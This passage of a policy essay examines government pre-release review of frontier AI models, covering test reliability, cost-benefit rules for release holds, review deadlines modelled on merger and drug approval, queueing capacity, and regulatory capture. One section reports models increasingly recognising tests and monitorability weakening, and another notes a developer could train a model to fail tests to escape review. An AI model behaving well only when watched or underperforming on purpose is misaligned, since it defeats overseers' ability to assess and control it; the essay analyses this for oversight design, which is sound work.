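The tested model may also differ from the one the public gets. Mythos Preview improved between April and May with a new version that kept the same name. Compressing a model's weights to save money can also change how it behaves. CAISI tested the compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai, the developer, appeared to serve that version to its own users. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that its copy worked. A reviewer of a closed model could require a fingerprint of the tested weights and rerun a small sample of tests on release day.

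The hardest problem is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and bad behaviour is also getting harder to catch in other ways. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release testing, several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

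If a model recognises that it is being tested, a positive result on a hacking test is still largely reliable, because a model that takes over the network has shown that it can. Recognition is a much bigger problem for tests of how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. If the model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result doesn't show how it will behave elsewhere. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI and Anthropic investigated the incident, but according to XenoSpectrum the two organisations disagree about whether the cause was better training or recognition of the test.

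cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that counting how often a model recognises a test doesn't resolve such disagreements. Anthropic reported signs that this recognition had shaped a real choice in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, but said little about whether the choices got better or worse. Testers could run the same scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible, and report the difference in behaviour. If they can't make the scenario realistic enough to fool the model, they should say that the result is not evidence of good behaviour.

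### Turning results into a recommendation

A simple rule is to recommend a hold if the expected harm it would prevent is greater than the losses the delay would cause. The expected harm prevented is the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. The losses include benefits that ordinary users and defenders would miss, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also advises developers to weigh.

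Suppose a major attack would cost $10 billion and each week of delay costs $50 million. The reviewer estimates that releasing the model now carries a 3% chance of such an attack, and that three weeks of repairs to the safeguards would cut this to 1%. Delaying release for the repairs would prevent an expected $200 million of harm at a cost of $150 million, so it would be worthwhile, though different figures could reverse that conclusion.

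| Option | Expected harm prevented | Cost of delay | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold for three weeks | $200 million | $150 million | +$50 million |
| Release only to selected defenders for three weeks | $180 million | $60 million | +$120 million |
| Hold for three weeks when an equally capable open-weight model is already public | $10 million | $150 million | −$140 million |
| Hold for eight weeks because the repair is slow | $200 million | $400 million | −$200 million |

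The reviewer has to estimate a figure like 3% from the hacking test results, the number of likely attackers and the state of their targets, and could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Reporting the break-even point is therefore better. In this example, a three-week hold is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of an attack by more than 1.5 percentage points ($150 million divided by $10 billion). Officials can then debate whether the true reduction is above that number, and intelligence agencies may have information that helps. Testers can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop. Another week of testing adds $50 million in delay costs, which is wasted if no plausible result would change the recommendation.

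The rule works badly for a man-made pandemic, because a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss can justify almost any delay, and nobody can tell a chance of one in 10,000 from one in a million. Setting a fixed limit is more honest for such harms. For example, officials could refuse release while the model gives untrained people substantial help with a dangerous step and testers can get past its safeguards within a day.

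No fix to Kimi K3's safeguards would have survived publication of its weights, so a hold could only have given people more time to prepare. The model had completed a full simulated attack and outperformed every other open-weight model that AISI and CAISI compared it with, but it was well behind the best closed models and unreliable even on an undefended network. If the two bodies had been advising someone with power over the release, these results would probably have supported a hold of a few weeks to warn organisations with weak defences. They would not have supported a permanent refusal, since another developer would probably have published a similar model within months.

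### Whether measurement is good enough for binding decisions

Many experts doubt that these tests are reliable enough to decide what a company may sell. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment" and that results often come without any statement of uncertainty. The government's own specialists largely agree. NIST has acknowledged that many evaluations come without a precise account of what was measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. In January NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". Two weeks later, government bodies from ten countries published a list of points they agreed on, but NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) called the consensus preliminary.

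Officials have to compare these tests with the evidence they would otherwise use, which is mostly the developer's own claims. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in ability, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private. More importantly, Z.ai published no results for hacking or safeguards, so without CAISI's imperfect tests the public would have had very little evidence about either.

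Developers' evidence has value. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan that it had spent 700,000 hours of chip time attacking its own systems before it previewed GPT-5.6, far more than a small public body could afford. But OpenAI had also written the danger threshold, run the tests and decided that the model fell below it. A reviewer can rerun a sample of the developer's tests and add tests that the developer has not seen, without repeating all the work.

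Current testing methods can support a temporary hold on a model's release after a dangerous finding, but they can't support a certificate that the model is safe. If testers have watched a model take over a network and checked that it didn't cheat, the immaturity of the field is a weak reason to ignore the result. They still have to show that attackers could not do the same with existing tools, and the government's case against Fable 5 looked weak on this point. A test that finds no danger provides much weaker evidence, because a model's failure to complete a task is hard to interpret. If a law required proof of safety before every release, testers could not yet provide it.

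Nguyen and colleagues propose labeling early findings as provisional and certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a single score. This approach suits closed models but not open-weight ones, for which a provisional test may be the only one finished before release.

Provisional methods improve fastest when outsiders can find their faults, as they could with CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Both models are Chinese, and ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Nguyen and colleagues suggest three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. The public level should also include the number of attempts, the computing budget and, where it is not secret, the pass mark, because outside experts cannot check a rating without them.

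## Setting a deadline and keeping pace with new releases

A review can produce sound evidence but finish too late to affect a release. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new top model about every two months. A reviewer who needed three months per model would either delay the release or still be testing the model after its successor came out.

### How often developers release new models

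The dates below are when anyone outside the company, including partners with early access, could first use each model.

| Developer | Some leading models of 2026 | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview, 7 April; Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 9 June; Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September; Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 9 November | 63, 84, 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, 5 March; GPT-5.5, 23 April; GPT-5.6, 26 June; GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 49, 64, 69 |
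| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February; Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | 223, with smaller models in between |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, 8 July; Grok 4.7, 21 September | 75 |

Most of the September dates come from DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026), which tracks frontier models. The date for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from partnerawesome's *AI Model Tracker*, and the date for Grok 4.5 comes from codingwithroby. The gaps for Google and xAI are upper limits, since either company may have released another strong model in between.

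Fable 5.2 came out 153 days after Fable 5, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in between. One 30-day review would take up about a fifth of that time. Fable 5.1 would have needed a review too, bringing the total to 60 days, or nearly 40%.

A 90-day review would last longer than any of the gaps between releases at Anthropic or OpenAI. It wouldn't necessarily make releases less frequent, because a developer could submit one model while the previous one was still under review. But customers would get every model up to three months later, and reviewers would often have two models from the same company at once.

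Developers also release many models below the top tier. DemandSphere's entries for September include 11 models from five American companies, counting versions that differ only in their safeguards as one model. Releases come in clusters, too. codingwithroby counted five frontier models that launched or came back online between 1 and 16 July, and in *July 2026 AI Releases*, Sankrityayan (2026) called that month the busiest yet.

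### How 90 days became 30

In the May draft of Executive Order 14409, the US government planned to ask developers for up to 90 days with a covered model, rather than 30, before they gave it to other trusted partners. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft, which already made participation voluntary and contained the same clause against mandatory licensing as the final order.

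The long window was meant to let officials do more of the testing themselves. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who had seen the draft. The official said there was "a lot of hand holding" in earlier evaluations, with the companies explaining what they expected the model to do. Agencies now felt ready to test the model alone, which takes longer because the testers have to build their own tools.

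David Sacks and several AI companies thought 90 days was too burdensome in such a fast-moving industry, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Some companies pushed for 14 days, The Decoder reported. Earlier in May, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had said that reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks", and Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation had warned that innovation would slow to "the speed of Washington" (both quoted in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, carvao, 2026). A tech industry source also told Axios that 90 days with the American government might stop a company from giving the model to allied countries for their own safety tests (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026).

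Trump postponed the order on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Axios reported that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had all spoken to him since the previous evening. Kahn (2026) describes Sacks and Zuckerberg as key lobbyists against the order in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Musk called the reports about his role false and wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. Semafor reported that OpenAI supported the draft. The dispute was partly about the length of the review, but Sacks also feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory in practice.

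Susie Wiles, Scott Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, then revived the order. WIRED reports that Sacks joined the decisive White House meeting by phone on 1 June, and that Trump approved the 30-day version that night because he felt enough of the industry supported it. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with winning the shorter window and keeping the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. Since the May draft was also voluntary, the shorter window was his only visible gain in the text. The lobbying firm BGR found one other notable change, the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials to consult. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that some in the industry had expected a period longer than 30 days.

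None of these accounts includes an estimate of how long the tests take. The deadline seems to be a compromise between 14 and 90 days, chosen because companies would accept it. It is still reasonable for testers who already know the developer's systems and start with working tools. Fourteen days would probably be too short for a full review of an unfamiliar model, but plenty for a minor update.

### When the deadline passes

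The White House order sets a maximum period of access but no rule for tests that are unfinished when it ends. Developers in a voluntary system can release their models at any time, so the order didn't need one, but a binding review does. The default outcome it sets for unfinished tests will affect how both the developer and the reviewer behave before the deadline.

| Default outcome | Who benefits from delay | What can go wrong |
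|---|---|---|
| Release allowed | The developer | A busy reviewer lets models through untested |
| Release barred | Anyone who wants the model stopped | Officials block a model by doing nothing, and give no reasons that a court could examine |
| Limited release | The partners who already have the model | Their competitors wait, and the temporary limit becomes permanent |

OpenAI's June proposal would allow a model to be released if CAISI ran out of time to review it, even if the cause was a shortage of staff or hardware. Khan, who analysed the proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that such a review can hold back a release only if CAISI has the capacity to finish in time. The review would be weakest when several developers submitted models together, when a tired team would also be most likely to miss something. Khan suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number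 of evaluations it must do, or replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

Requiring companies to wait for the reviewer's decision would prevent them from releasing untested models. But it would also let officials block a release without giving written reasons. They could leave an application in a queue, and the company would have no finding to challenge.

Limited release is the better default for closed models. If the 30 days end while testers are still trying to get past a model's safeguards, the developer could give the model to selected defenders while testing continues for up to two more weeks. Officials would then have to issue a reasoned order or let the general release go ahead. The developer would get some income and feedback in the meantime, and the reviewer would have a second deadline it couldn't postpone.

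Developers already release some models this way. Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon through a programme for trusted cyber defenders, with paying customers to follow, according to DemandSphere. This can also work for open-weight models if the developer delays only the publication of the weights. The Chinese developer Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 as a hosted service, then posted the weights on 28 August after a safety review. A reviewer who ran out of time could allow the hosted service and hold back the weights for two weeks. This default would do little for a developer without a hosted service, so the law should let such a developer use another company's.

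### Clocks in merger and foreign-investment reviews

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 set deadlines for American merger regulators. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, then usually wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies may complete the deal. To block it, an agency must persuade a court.

The agencies can extend the wait by sending a "second request" for documents and data. The wait then normally ends 30 days after the companies have substantially complied. In recent years the agencies have done this for only about 2% of reported deals, so most mergers get a quick answer. The hard ones often take about a year because companies may have to hand over millions of documents.

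This is a good way to concentrate effort on difficult cases, but an AI developer could release several generations of models in a year, so an AI review would need a narrower request and a limit on the pause. Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March, and on day 12 the reviewer discovers that the promised version without safeguards is missing. The clock stops for the five days the developer takes to supply it, and the deadline moves from 31 March to 5 April. Without this pause, the developer could use up the review period by answering slowly. But a reviewer who could stop the clock for any reason could keep postponing the deadline, so an independent official should settle disputes about what is missing within a day or two.

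The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks. It has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation, with 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide. The first 45 days begin only when the committee accepts the filing as complete, and companies normally have three business days to answer its questions.

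Companies that are running out of time often withdraw and resubmit their filing to restart the clock, because the committee may otherwise recommend blocking the deal. The formal limits did not prevent politics from affecting the timing of Nippon Steel's plan to buy U.S. Steel. The company refiled in September 2024, which moved the decision past the November presidential election. The committee failed to agree in December, and President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025. His successor later allowed it on new terms.

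A reviewer could also pressure developers to withdraw and resubmit by hinting that it would otherwise issue a bad finding. A review that took four months could then appear in the statistics as several that each met the deadline. To prevent this, a law could allow resubmission only when the developer had changed the model or its safeguards, and require the reviewer to publish the total time from the first submission.

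### What deadlines did to drug approval

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers the best evidence on how deadlines affect the quality of decisions. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA, and the FDA has agreed to targets for how quickly it reviews applications. It first aimed to complete 90% of standard reviews within 12 months and 90% of priority reviews, which are for drugs that offer a major advance, within six. The standard target later fell to ten months. Since 2012, the clock for most new kinds of drug has started 60 days after submission, once the FDA has checked that the application is complete. The FDA can extend the target by three months if a company adds important new data.

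Congress's auditors reported in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The deadlines don't account for the whole drop, because the fees also paid for many more reviewers.

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked in the *New England Journal of Medicine* whether the targets had also made approvals less safe. They found that approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times. The figures are very imprecise because few drugs were withdrawn, and the 95% interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

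FDA staff disputed the data and the result in a letter to the journal. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected some of their data and stood by their conclusion, so the pattern deserves more weight than the original odds ratios. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. In 2017 Nicholas Downing and colleagues studied 222 drugs and biological treatments approved between 2001 and 2010. They found safety problems after approval about 1.9 times as often among those approved near a deadline. Products reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the rest.

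None of these studies was an experiment. Reviewers may spend longest on the most doubtful drugs, which would then reach the deadline more often and cause more problems later even if nobody had rushed. The good record of quick reviews fits this explanation, since easy cases finish early. But the bunching is hard to explain without the deadlines, and officials facing a deadline have less time to resolve doubts that arise late.

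The FDA's experience also shows that a deadline can affect decisions even when missing it doesn't lead to automatic approval. The agency relies on Congress to keep renewing the fees, and companies watch whether it meets its targets. An AI reviewer would face similar pressure, whatever the default result of missing a deadline. It should therefore be able to report "unfinished" as a result distinct from "no danger found", and should publish how long each review took. If most favourable findings came in the last three days before the deadline, Congress would have reason to suspect that the reviewer was rushing.

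### Why a reviewer needs spare capacity

How often a reviewer misses its deadline depends heavily on how busy it is. A simple model from queueing theory shows why. Suppose models arrive at random at an average rate of λ a month. One team reviews them in turn and could complete an average of μ a month if it always had work. If the length of each review also varies at random (following what statisticians call an exponential distribution), the average time from submission to result is

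*T* = 1/(μ − λ)

This includes waiting and testing. If two models arrive a month and the team has a capacity of 2.5, a review takes an average of 1/(2.5 − 2) = 2 months. Testing takes 0.4 months, or about 12 days, and the other 48 days are spent waiting. A capacity of 4 cuts the average to 1/(4 − 2) = half a month. The chance that a review takes longer than *t* months is e^−(μ − λ)*t*, which gives the last column below.

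| Capacity per month | Share of time the team is busy | Average time per review | Reviews that take over a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 80% | 2 months | 61% |
| 3 | 67% | 1 month | 37% |
| 4 | 50% | Half a month | 14% |
| 5 | 40% | A third of a month | 5% |

Increasing capacity by 60%, from 2.5 to 4, therefore cuts the average time by three quarters. The example also illustrates Khan's warning about capacity. With a capacity of 2.5, a one-month deadline and permission to release by default, most models would go on sale before the reviewer had finished. That share would be somewhat lower if the reviewer dropped each model that missed the deadline.

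A capacity of 5 would be hard to defend in a budget hearing, because the team would have no model to review 60% of the time. But that slack lets the team meet the deadline in a month like September. The testers could use the quiet weeks to build new tests and re-examine older models, as long as they could stop when a new model arrived.

Real releases would differ from this model in ways that partly offset each other. Developers watch their competitors and often launch at the same time, which makes queues longer, but they can also tell the reviewer about a release months ahead, which makes arrivals easier to plan for. Making the length of reviews more predictable would also reduce delays. If every review took exactly 12 days, a team that can complete 2.5 reviews a month would take an average of 1.2 months per model, including time in the queue, instead of 2.

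Splitting the staff into several teams reduces the wait but not the length of each review. The staff of about 50 estimated earlier could run three four-week reviews at once. If two models arrived each month and review lengths varied as before, a model would wait an average of nine days before its review began. The total of 37 days would miss a 30-day deadline, so the reviewer would also have to shorten each review.

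### Doing the work before the clock starts

Reviewers can save time most easily at the start of a review. If testers receive an early version of the model two months before release, they can connect it to their tools, find out which prompts work and run the slow experiments. They then need to repeat only the most important tests on the final version. A reviewer that normally spends 10 of its 30 days on setup could spend those days attacking the safeguards instead.

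A standing set of tests also saves time, but the reviewer has to keep replacing it. Six weeks after CAISI used ExploitBench to assess Kimi K3, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the same test, according to DemandSphere. A reviewer probably needs to always be preparing harder tests, including some that no developer has seen.

Automation can speed up reading the test records as well as running the tests. Suppose testers set 200 tasks and run ten attempts at each, with each attempt taking two hours. These 2,000 attempts would take more than five months one after another, but only 40 hours if the developer provided enough computing capacity to run 100 at a time. A person who spent ten minutes reading each record would then need more than eight working weeks. If software picked out the most suspicious 10%, reading those would take less than one week. The reviewer should also read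 a random sample of the rest, and shouldn't rely only on software built on the developer's own models, because that software might miss the same things as the model under review.

Governments could avoid repeating each other's work by sharing records of their tests. Sharing verdicts would be less useful, because each country may set a different limit on acceptable risk. If AISI had already run 300 attempts at a hacking task, CAISI could check 30 of them and spend its own time on something else. Drug regulators do something similar for cancer treatments. In Project Orbis, the FDA and several foreign agencies review the same application at about the same time and reach their own decisions. For AI, the obstacle is partly political. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October whether the August framework lets developers share models with foreign governments.

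### Deciding which updates need a full review

Reviewers could not have spent a full month on each of September's 11 American models. OpenAI's proposal calls for clear thresholds to determine when a later version needs another evaluation, but doesn't set them.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. DemandSphere describes Grok 4.7 as a new and larger base model, although its name suggests a modest update. On a test of scientific computer work, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%, up from 24.7% for Fable 5. Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash on the previous model rather than a new base, but its score on a programming test still rose from 81.6% to 90.8%. Google says the new version uses more tokens to think. These scores don't measure danger, but they show how much performance can change between neighbouring versions.

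A better rule would start with a two- or three-day screening of every new version. Testers would run a small set of hacking and biology tasks and check that the old safeguards still worked. The developer could release the version immediately if the results stayed within a margin set in advance. A full review would follow if scores rose beyond that margin, or if the developer had weakened a safeguard or added tools that let the model act on more systems.

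Testers should compare each update with the last version that had a full review. Suppose a five-point rise triggers a full review, and a developer releases six updates that each add four points. If testers compare each update only with the one before, the model gains 24 points without a full review. Under the recommended comparison, the second update would trigger one because the total rise would be eight points.

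This sorting would shorten the queue considerably. In the earlier example, two models arrived each month, the team could review 2.5 a month, and each model took two months on average to get through review. If half the arrivals were minor updates that a separate screening team could clear, only one model a month would reach the main team. The average time would fall to 1/(2.5 − 1) = 0.67 months, or about 20 days, without increasing the main team's capacity.

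Developers could also get some changes approved in advance. In 2022 Congress let makers of medical devices submit a plan for future modifications. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it describes without a new application. An AI developer might describe a monthly update that improves the model's writing and commit to testing whether its hacking ability has changed. If the tests showed an increase, the plan would no longer cover the update.

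### Re-examination after release

Some dangers appear only after many people have used a model. Users find new ways past the safeguards, and other companies build better software around the model. A price cut can also increase the danger. At $10 per million tokens, a hacking attempt that uses 100 million tokens costs $1,000. If the price fell to $2, an attacker could make five attempts for the same money.

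CAISI's May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI allow it to assess models after release as well as before. A review law could make this routine, with a short re-examination after about a month and another whenever someone reports a serious bypass of the model's safeguards. The developer would supply its records of attempted misuse, which don't exist until the public has the model. If the testers hadn't finished a review by its deadline, they would continue it during the first month after release.

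Re-examination has to happen much faster for AI than for drugs. In the study by Downing and colleagues, about a third of the products had a safety problem after approval, and the first one appeared a median of more than four years later. Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable public model for only 84 days. A re-examination a year after release would usually cover a model that most customers had stopped using, although its successors might have the same weaknesses.

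A government can review a closed model more briefly before release if it reviews the model at greater length afterward, because the developer can still fix or withdraw it. The government has to finish its full review of an open-weight model before the developer publishes the weights, even if that delays the release.

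## Preventing the review from becoming consultation with developers

Many ways to speed up a review also bring reviewers closer to developers. Officials get early copies of models, borrow the developer's software and call its engineers when a test fails. If officials and the developer also use those conversations to decide what to test and what counts as passing, the government is only consulting the developer rather than reviewing its model.

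Four questions help an outsider tell a review from a consultation with developers: who wrote the standard, who supplied the evidence, who could object, and whether any finding could have changed the release.

Suppose a model may be able to break into a hospital's network. In a review, officials set the pass mark, their own testers use the model to attack a simulated network, hospital security staff can challenge the method, and a bad result delays the launch. In a consultation, the developer proposes the pass mark, shows officials its own results and launches on the date it had planned. Real arrangements usually fall between the two.

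### Who wrote the American standard

On 4 May 2026 the New York Times reported that the White House was considering a working group of technology executives and officials to plan oversight of new models. Officials had described some of the plans to executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before, according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). Hatheway objected that a group designed with the companies under review could not be independent. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* listed people the group would leave out, including independent researchers, consumer advocates, labour representatives and state regulators.

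The June executive order instead gave the drafting to three departments, but directed them to work with developers on the framework. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider, the Office of the National Cyber Director sent the companies the draft, and they submitted their edits jointly. The edits are not public. They may have corrected technical mistakes or weakened the rules.

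It is harder to establish who saw the finished framework at the White House on 4 August, because there is no public attendance list. The Information reported beforehand that the administration had invited staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other major companies. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) mentions "executives" from those three companies, Meta and Nvidia. *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) leaves out Google but adds Microsoft and "a variety of smaller companies". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) refers only to "a handful of tech firms".

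Most of these accounts can be reconciled. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports several staff-level meetings that day. A source told Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Some smaller companies may therefore have come to the White House without seeing the text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia are on every detailed list of attendees, and none of the reports names a smaller company that attended.

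The reports also seem to disagree about what the large companies already knew. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* says Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. This is consistent with the account of the July edits only if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had seen a draft but not the final version.

Smaller developers had some contact with officials earlier. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) relays a report that Reflection AI, a young company, joined OpenAI and Anthropic at a 19 May briefing on the planned order. But Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that by September, smaller and open-source companies were generally missing from the talks.

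It is unclear whether this hurt them. The framework exempts open-weight models, so their makers face fewer obstacles than the leading developers. But Nolan found that some did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, and feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. A company that has never seen the rules also can't easily decide whether to volunteer.

### Evidence, objections and consequences

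The government had some evidence of its own from CAISI's tests of GPT-5.6 and of the repaired safeguards on Fable 5. But the warning that reportedly prompted the order against Anthropic came from Amazon, and OpenAI kept engineers in Washington while CAISI worked. Without published results, outsiders can't tell how much the government relied on its own tests.

Companies were much better placed to object than anyone else. Their complaints helped to cut the planned access period from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed the order. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, asked the president in a letter to publish the framework. They accepted that some portions might have to stay secret, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing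 the rules only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, but there is no sign that their letter changed anything.

On 7 August, the non-profit Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, to ask four agencies for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. One office replied that it would need more than 20 days "due to limited resources". When the group sued on 1 September, no agency had produced any records, according to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026).

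The record on the fourth question looks least like mere consultation. In June the government took two models off the market and delayed a third, which OpenAI says it changed after talking to officials. Officials also seem to have kept vetting early users. An index of withheld records, described below, lists messages to developers about cleared partners, the latest dated 17 September, more than two months after GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

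Developers helped write the rules for the American process and almost nobody else could comment, an arrangement companies like. But officials could still stop a release, and companies dislike that kind of power.

### The case for secrecy and for close contact

The White House did not explain its secrecy when Semafor asked in August. It later argued that parts of the process had to stay secret because national-security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

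The government gave fuller grounds on 30 October, when it refused Protect Democracy's request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with the group in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the refusal letter and its index. The government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. One was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 were messages telling developers which trusted partners could use a model early. Officials said the names came from confidential customer lists, and that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security".

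Some of this is convincing. A published list of companies with early access to a powerful hacking tool would show thieves whom to attack. A developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model to fail them and escape review. But neither argument justifies withholding the ordinary parts of a rulebook, such as how to submit a model, who decides and how a company can complain. A seven-page framework probably contains some rules of that kind, yet the government said it could not release even an extract.

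The legal grounds also don't fit well with what officials said earlier. The national security exemption applies only to properly classified material, but the official's remark to Axios in August about not broadcasting unclassified material suggests that all or much of the framework was unclassified then. The government also claimed an exemption for internal documents, although it had gone over the framework with several companies. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that papers exchanged with outsiders who were pursuing their own interests did not count as internal. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's claims in this case.

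In a letter before the August meeting, five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of the policy within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). The framework could take the same form.

There is a stronger case for talking closely to developers than for secrecy. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Developers' engineers know which prompts bring out a model's abilities, what changed during training and how long a safeguard takes to repair. Officials who wrote rules without this knowledge might demand an early version of a model, even if testing it would reveal little about the finished one, or ask for weights in a form that makes theft easier. It was also natural to begin with the three laboratories whose models were most likely to qualify.

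A reviewer can use a developer's information without letting the developer choose the test. Suppose one of the developer's engineers says that 5 million tokens are enough for a realistic hacking attempt. A reviewer with its own computing budget can check this by trying 100 million. Without that budget, it has to accept the figure, which in effect lets the developer set the standard.

### How capture works

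George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, for instance to keep out competitors. They succeed because a few companies each have a lot at stake, while the cost to everyone else is thinly spread. If a weaker AI review saved five developers $100 million a year each and cost the public $1 billion in expected damage, the cost would be about $3 per American. A developer would readily spend several million dollars to protect its savings, but few citizens would write a letter to save $3.

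Stigler's theory does not easily explain cases in which an industry loses, such as when Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980 over the objections of much of both industries. The theory also fits AI only partly, because banks and hospitals have concentrated interests in stopping AI-assisted hacking, and developers disagree about how strict the review should be. If the leading closed developers controlled the process, an exemption for open-weight models would be an odd result, since it spares some of their competitors. The exemption might still suit them if buyers came to treat a government review as a seal of approval.

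In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how companies can influence American agencies without lobbying or favours, by sending them too much information. Agencies have to consider the material people send them, and courts may fault them for ignoring a serious point, but nothing limits how much a company can send. A company can submit thousands of pages of technical detail that public-interest groups can't afford to answer, and the agency then spends its time on the questions the company has raised.

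A government AI reviewer with only 30 days would be especially vulnerable to being overwhelmed with documents. If a developer delivered 2,000 pages on the first day, a team of 14 could split them up and still have about 140 pages each to read before running any tests. The reviewer could instead require a summary of perhaps 20 pages that links each safety claim to a test the reviewer's staff can rerun.

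Shared outlook is the hardest form of capture to detect, because it can influence officials without anyone seeking a favour. James Kwak called it "cultural capture" in a 2014 essay on financial regulators. Officials are more easily persuaded by people they identify with, admire or see often. A tester who studied with a developer's engineers and talks to them every week may come to accept their view of which risks are acceptable without questioning it. The engineers may also be right, so a tester's agreement with them is only weak evidence of capture.

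*Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the book that contains Kwak's essay, sets a demanding standard of proof. Its editors, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argue that anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry deliberately acted to cause the shift. The cut from 90 days to 30 meets part of this standard, because companies lobbied for a shorter period and got one. But nobody has shown that the public needed 90 days, and a well-prepared team may be able to do the work in 30.

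### Evidence from American rulemaking

In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee tested whether business influences federal rules more than other groups do. They studied over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001, mostly on technical subjects such as workplace and transport safety, and almost 1,700 public comments. For each rule, they compared what commenters wanted with how the rule changed between its proposed and final versions.

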